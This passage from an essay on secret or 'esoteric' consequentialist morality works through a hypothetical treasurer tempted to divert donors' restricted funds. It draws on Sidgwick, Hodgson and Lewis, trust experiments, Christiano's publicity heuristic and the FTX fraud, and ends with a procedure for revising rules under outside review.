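Williams had this doctrine in mind when he wrote of "Government House utilitarianism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, he was insinuating that it suited colonialism. The treasurer would be managing her donors much as colonial governors managed their subjects, because the donors would still believe their money was paying for one programme while she spent it on another.

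Sidgwick's best-known recent defenders are de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013), in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish translation of a 2010 paper. They imagine a general who quietly spares a deserter with two small children. If other soldiers heard that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well, but only one or two trusted people know. They also accept that a surgeon would be right to kill one patient and use the organs to save four others if the surgeon could be certain that nobody would ever know. Because real surgeons never have such certainty, de Lazari-Radek and Singer think it is probably best to say, even in private, that no doctor should consider such a killing.

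Some philosophers reply that a morality has to be public to count as a morality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that a definition cannot settle whether a secret act is right. Eggleston (2013) agrees in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, and argues that even the mildest version of the requirement begs the question and is too demanding. Hooker points out in *Publicity in morality* that act-consequentialists judge even blaming and recommending by their consequences, so they could hardly accept the requirement anyway.

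Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, thinks most of the usual objections fail, but he offers one of his own. Moral theories imply that certain people should bear certain burdens. He argues that whether someone has good reason to accept a burden depends heavily on how things look from her position, so a theory cannot justify the burden if its reasons are hidden from her. A strict consequentialist can reply that a burden may be worth imposing whether or not anyone explains it. She should still accept part of his argument, because the donors know better than the treasurer how much it would harm them to learn that she had misled them, and she cannot ask them if she diverts the money in secret.

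### Secrecy as a warning

De Lazari-Radek and Singer also give consequentialist reasons for being open in most cases, and one of them bears directly on self-distrust. They picture colonial administrators discussing how best to govern people whom they never consult. Such officials, they say, tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the imperial government is best. People who keep a plan secret lose the criticism that might have shown them their mistake.

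The need for secrecy can also be evidence that the plan is bad. On her original error rates, the treasurer decides to divert in 45 justified cases and 190 unjustified ones. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 95% of the unjustified diversions would have to be secret but only half of the justified ones would, because the donors or trustees would agree to the other half if she asked. That leaves about 22 justified secret diversions and 180 unjustified ones, so the chance that a secret diversion is justified is about 11%, compared with 19% for all the diversions and about 70% for those she could make openly. If justified and unjustified diversions needed secrecy equally often, the need for secrecy would not be evidence either way.

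It also depends on whom she is hiding the plan from. Haukelid hid his plan from the Germans but put his doubts to London, and a family sheltering refugees hides them from the police who would arrest them. In neither case did secrecy exclude the people who could have corrected a mistake. The treasurer would be hiding her plan from the donors, the trustees and the auditor, who are the most likely to find a mistake in it. If she would not be willing to tell anyone with the power to stop her, that is a bad sign.

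People who admit that they would keep such secrets lose trust even when they are sincere. After Singer proposed in a debate that people give roughly 10% of their income to charity, far less than he had once seemed to demand, *Singer and the Noble Lie* cited his defence of secrecy and concluded that he was almost certainly feigning moderation. A reader replied that Singer may simply have changed his emphasis, but someone who has said in print that it can be right to hide what morality requires has trouble proving that he isn't doing so.

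### Whether others can rely on someone who calculates

D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that act-utilitarians could not rely on one another, even if they never made a mistake and all knew this. Peped's *Summary* of the debate sets out his premises. Promises and truthful statements are valuable because people expect others to keep promises and tell the truth. Perfect act-utilitarians do so only when it has the best consequences, which it usually does only if the other person already expects it. Each therefore has a reason to be truthful only if the other expects truthfulness, and a reason to expect it only if the other has a reason to be truthful. Hodgson thought that nothing in act-utilitarianism could give either of them that reason in the first place.

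David Lewis replied to Hodgson in 1972 with an example. Two act-utilitarians sit in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one, and the result is good only if they press the same colour. One of them sends the message "I pushed red". Hodgson's argument implies that the other has no reason to believe it, which is absurd. Lewis held that Hodgson had wrongly assumed that the two know nothing about each other except that both are rational utilitarians. They can also know that they habitually tell the truth when they want to pass on true beliefs, and this habit is consistent with utilitarianism. Singer added that a useful practice of truth-telling is itself a good consequence, so act-utilitarians would have reason to build one up.

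Lewis seems to be right about people who want the same outcome, but the treasurer and her donors may want different ones. The donors want their programme to continue, and she wants to save as many people as possible. Her position is closer to another case Hodgson discussed, that of a single act-utilitarian living among people who are not act-utilitarians. If others know how she makes decisions, they may refuse to rely on her, and she will lose chances to do good that a more ordinary person would have had.

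The economist John Harsanyi argued similarly, in an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, that rules affect what people do before anyone has a chance to break them. If people are sure that others will respect their property and keep promises, they have more incentive to work and save, and they can make plans. An act-utilitarian deciding whether to break a promise takes the other person's past expectations as fixed, so she leaves these benefits out. Harsanyi concluded that a society of rule-utilitarians would do better. Singer and Lewis can answer that she should count her act's effect on future expectations. But a secret act has little effect on those expectations, so this answer gives the treasurer little reason to refuse.

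Experiments suggest that people place less trust in those who calculate. *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports five studies in which participants learned how someone had answered dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. Participants rated people who refused to sacrifice anyone as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and trusted them with more money in economic games. Four further studies by Everett and colleagues in 2018, with 2,086 participants, found the same preference.

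Later studies showed that how people judge someone who calculates consequences depends on what the calculation recommends. In a 2018 study, participants preferred a friend or spouse who put family first over one who gave everybody's welfare equal weight, but they had no such preference for a political leader. In 2021 Everett and many collaborators tested nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries with dilemmas from the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants had less trust in leaders who would harm some people to save more, but more trust in leaders who would send help wherever it did the most good.

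A treasurer could therefore tell her donors that she cares about everyone equally without alarming many of them, but she would probably alarm them if she said she would break her word for a good enough result. The experiments measure how much others trust people who refuse to push the man, not whether those people are more honest with money, so the trust could be misplaced.

### Acting as if everyone knew

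In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a consequentialist compare the consequences of her options as usual, but pretend that choosing one makes everybody know she is the kind of person who chooses it. This way she counts other people's trust even when she could deceive them. When she considers breaking a promise, she counts the harm that would have followed if the other person had known from the start that she would break it.

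The treasurer can apply Christiano's rule to a secret diversion that reliable reviewers have approved, with an expected gain of 2.5 lives. Suppose her charity's restricted funds save 1,000 lives a year and she expects one such diversion a year. If donors who knew of her policy would give even 0.5% less, the policy would lose five lives a year to gain 2.5. Under the rule she should refuse, even if she is sure no donor will find out. The policy would save more lives than it lost only if donors who knew of it would reduce their gifts by less than 0.25%.

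Christiano gives several reasons for a consequentialist to act as if everybody will know what she does, even though they often won't. People judge character from tone of voice, reputation and their experience of similar people, so they may have a fair idea of what she would do in secret. He also expects them to react more strongly to wrongdoing that was hard to detect. If the chance of detection falls from 50% to 5% but people react ten times as strongly, the expected damage stays the same. One reader replied that most people do not adjust their anger to the odds of getting caught. Another objected that a consequentialist should care about what will happen, not what would happen if everybody knew.

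These objections leave out an advantage the rule has for someone who distrusts herself. The treasurer no longer has to estimate her chance of being found out, which she would badly want to be low. She still has to estimate how donors would react, and she could persuade herself that they would be delighted if only they understood. She can avoid this by asking some donors about the policy in general terms.

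Christiano does not treat promises as inviolable, and he says he would probably lie if declining to answer a question would itself reveal something he wanted to keep private. About six years later he still broadly endorsed the post, but thought his earlier attempts to justify ordinary moral norms purely by their consequences had involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error". *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* also notes that people find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who is protecting a reputation for honesty, so they may be wary of integrity based on calculation. The treasurer can at least tell donors truthfully that she refuses because she does not trust herself to make exceptions. This is more reassuring than telling them she has not yet found a worthwhile exception.

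### FTX and "naive" consequentialism

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and could not return billions of dollars that its customers had deposited. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he had said he was making money to give it away. A year later a New York jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison, after finding that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

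The jury had to decide whether Bankman-Fried intended to defraud people, not why. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm Alameda Research, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules against lying and stealing did not fit into that framework. She had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with the prosecution. In messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper a few days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried agreed that his talk about ethics had largely been a front. No court has settled whether he believed in breaking rules for the greater good, used the idea as cover, or did some of each.

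Many of the movement's supporters blamed "naive" consequentialism. William MacAskill, one of its founders, said his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) had already warned that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* (2022) that a utilitarian who knows how often people misjudge such cases will be reliably honest, and that critics confuse utilitarianism with a foolish way of applying it. MacAskill later came to doubt that any calculation explained the fraud, citing Eugene Soltes's research on white-collar criminals, who seldom weigh the consequences carefully before they begin.

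The word "naive" covers two faults. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* defines naive consequentialists as people who count only the first-order effects of an act, such as a doctor who kills a patient for her organs and forgets what this would do to trust in hospitals. The treasurer is not naive in this sense, since she allowed for the donors who would leave when she arrived at her figure of 40 lives. But she is naive in Chappell's sense, because she is 90% confident without considering how often people in her position are wrong. People can also easily call a calculation naive after it has ended in disaster, but that doesn't help someone who has to recognise the fault beforehand.

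Bankman-Fried's case alone cannot show that consequentialists are more likely than other people to commit fraud. Researchers would have to compare how often consequentialists who control other people's money steal it with how often others in that position do. Many people with no interest in moral theory have taken customers' deposits. The case also doesn't show that a fixed refusal would have stopped Bankman-Fried, since he might have adopted one and then ignored it.

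### How a refusal fails

Bankman-Fried told the jury that he had believed Alameda was allowed to borrow from FTX. Whatever he really believed, the treasurer's similar excuse of a temporary loan lets her break her rule while thinking she is keeping it. She should notice when she starts using a new word for an act the rule already covers, especially if she thought of the word only after she wanted the money. She can also describe the transaction to the auditor without naming it and ask what he would call it.

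She can also fail by doubting herself selectively, which is harder to see because it looks like humility. Suppose the treasurer distrusts her judgement that she should report the unsafe medicine, which would embarrass the charity, but trusts her judgement that a loan would do no harm. She is then using self-distrust to reach the conclusions she already prefers. A written record would help her notice this. If it shows ten occasions when she deferred to a rule or to somebody else, and deferring spared her an awkward conversation every time, she has probably been choosing when to doubt herself.

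She may also keep the rule after the reasons for it have gone. The disease the donors wanted to fight may have disappeared, or the charity may now have reviewers who catch nearly all the mistakes the rule was meant to prevent. By then she may be proud of never having touched a restricted fund, and her colleagues may admire her for it. If nobody at the charity can name a mistake the rule still prevents, she is close to what Smart called rule worship.

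### Changing the rule

The treasurer therefore needs a procedure for changing her rule that does not let her change it just to get what she wants. Each part of the procedure below guards against a particular mistake.

1. **Decide away from the tempting case.** She reviews the rule on a date fixed in advance, and a change applies only to funds that come up afterwards. She then gains nothing from a clever argument about the fund in front of her. If the argument is good, she loses one justified diversion by waiting.
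2. **State the change generally.** As Sidgwick says, an exception that is valid for her must be valid for everyone in the same circumstances. She should write it as a rule for treasurers with ordinary judgement and defend it openly. Sidgwick thought that when a profession had relaxed a moral rule, it had mostly done so for the convenience of individuals, and people find it harder to disguise convenience when they have to argue in public.
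3. **Get an outside review.** Somebody else should choose the reviewers and give them the original papers. At least one of them should know the donors' programme well.
4. **Count the costs of past refusals.** Without a record of the people whom her refusals failed to save, she would have evidence only in favour of the rule.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-consequentialism, people should change an existing rule only if the change has greater expected value than keeping it.

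Suppose that over six years the treasurer refuses twelve diversions that she believes are justified. Each time, she writes down what she expects the money would have achieved. At the review, the finance director of another charity finds out what happened to both programmes in each case. Nobody can observe what the diversions would have done, so the director estimates it from similar programmes that did get extra money. By these estimates, three diversions would each have saved 10 lives and nine would each have led to 40 more deaths. Her refusals therefore lost 30 lives and saved 360, so she should keep the rule.

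In all three mistaken refusals, the donors' programme had closed, nobody could trace the donors to ask for their consent, and the money was sitting in the bank. A fourth case fits the same description, but there the programme reopened after a few months and needed its money back. An exception for closed programmes would have been right in three of the four cases, but it would have saved 30 lives in those three and lost 40 in the fourth.

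She could limit the exception to programmes that have been closed for at least a year, and it would then have been right three times out of three. She has chosen this wording after seeing the results, however, and three cases are very few. A simple correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

(3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%

That is exactly her break-even point, so she does not yet have a reason to change the rule. She asks other charities for their records, and the reviewers find 20 more funds that fit the new wording. In 19 of them it would have been right to move the money. Using only these new cases, the estimate is 20/22, or about 91%, and the expected gain is

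0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 40 = 9.1 − 3.6 = 5.5

lives each time. Laplace's rule starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, which is generous when most tempting diversions are bad, so a cautious reviewer might ask for still more cases.

If the reviewers are satisfied, the trustees can adopt the exception and publish it, so that donors know about it before they give. English charity law has long had a similar procedure, cy-près, which lets a court or the Charity Commission redirect a gift whose original purpose has failed. The trustees should also let someone other than the treasurer decide where the money goes, because she would be tempted to choose her favourite programme. The fund she was first tempted to redirect is still paying for a working programme, so the new exception does not cover it, and she leaves the money where it is.
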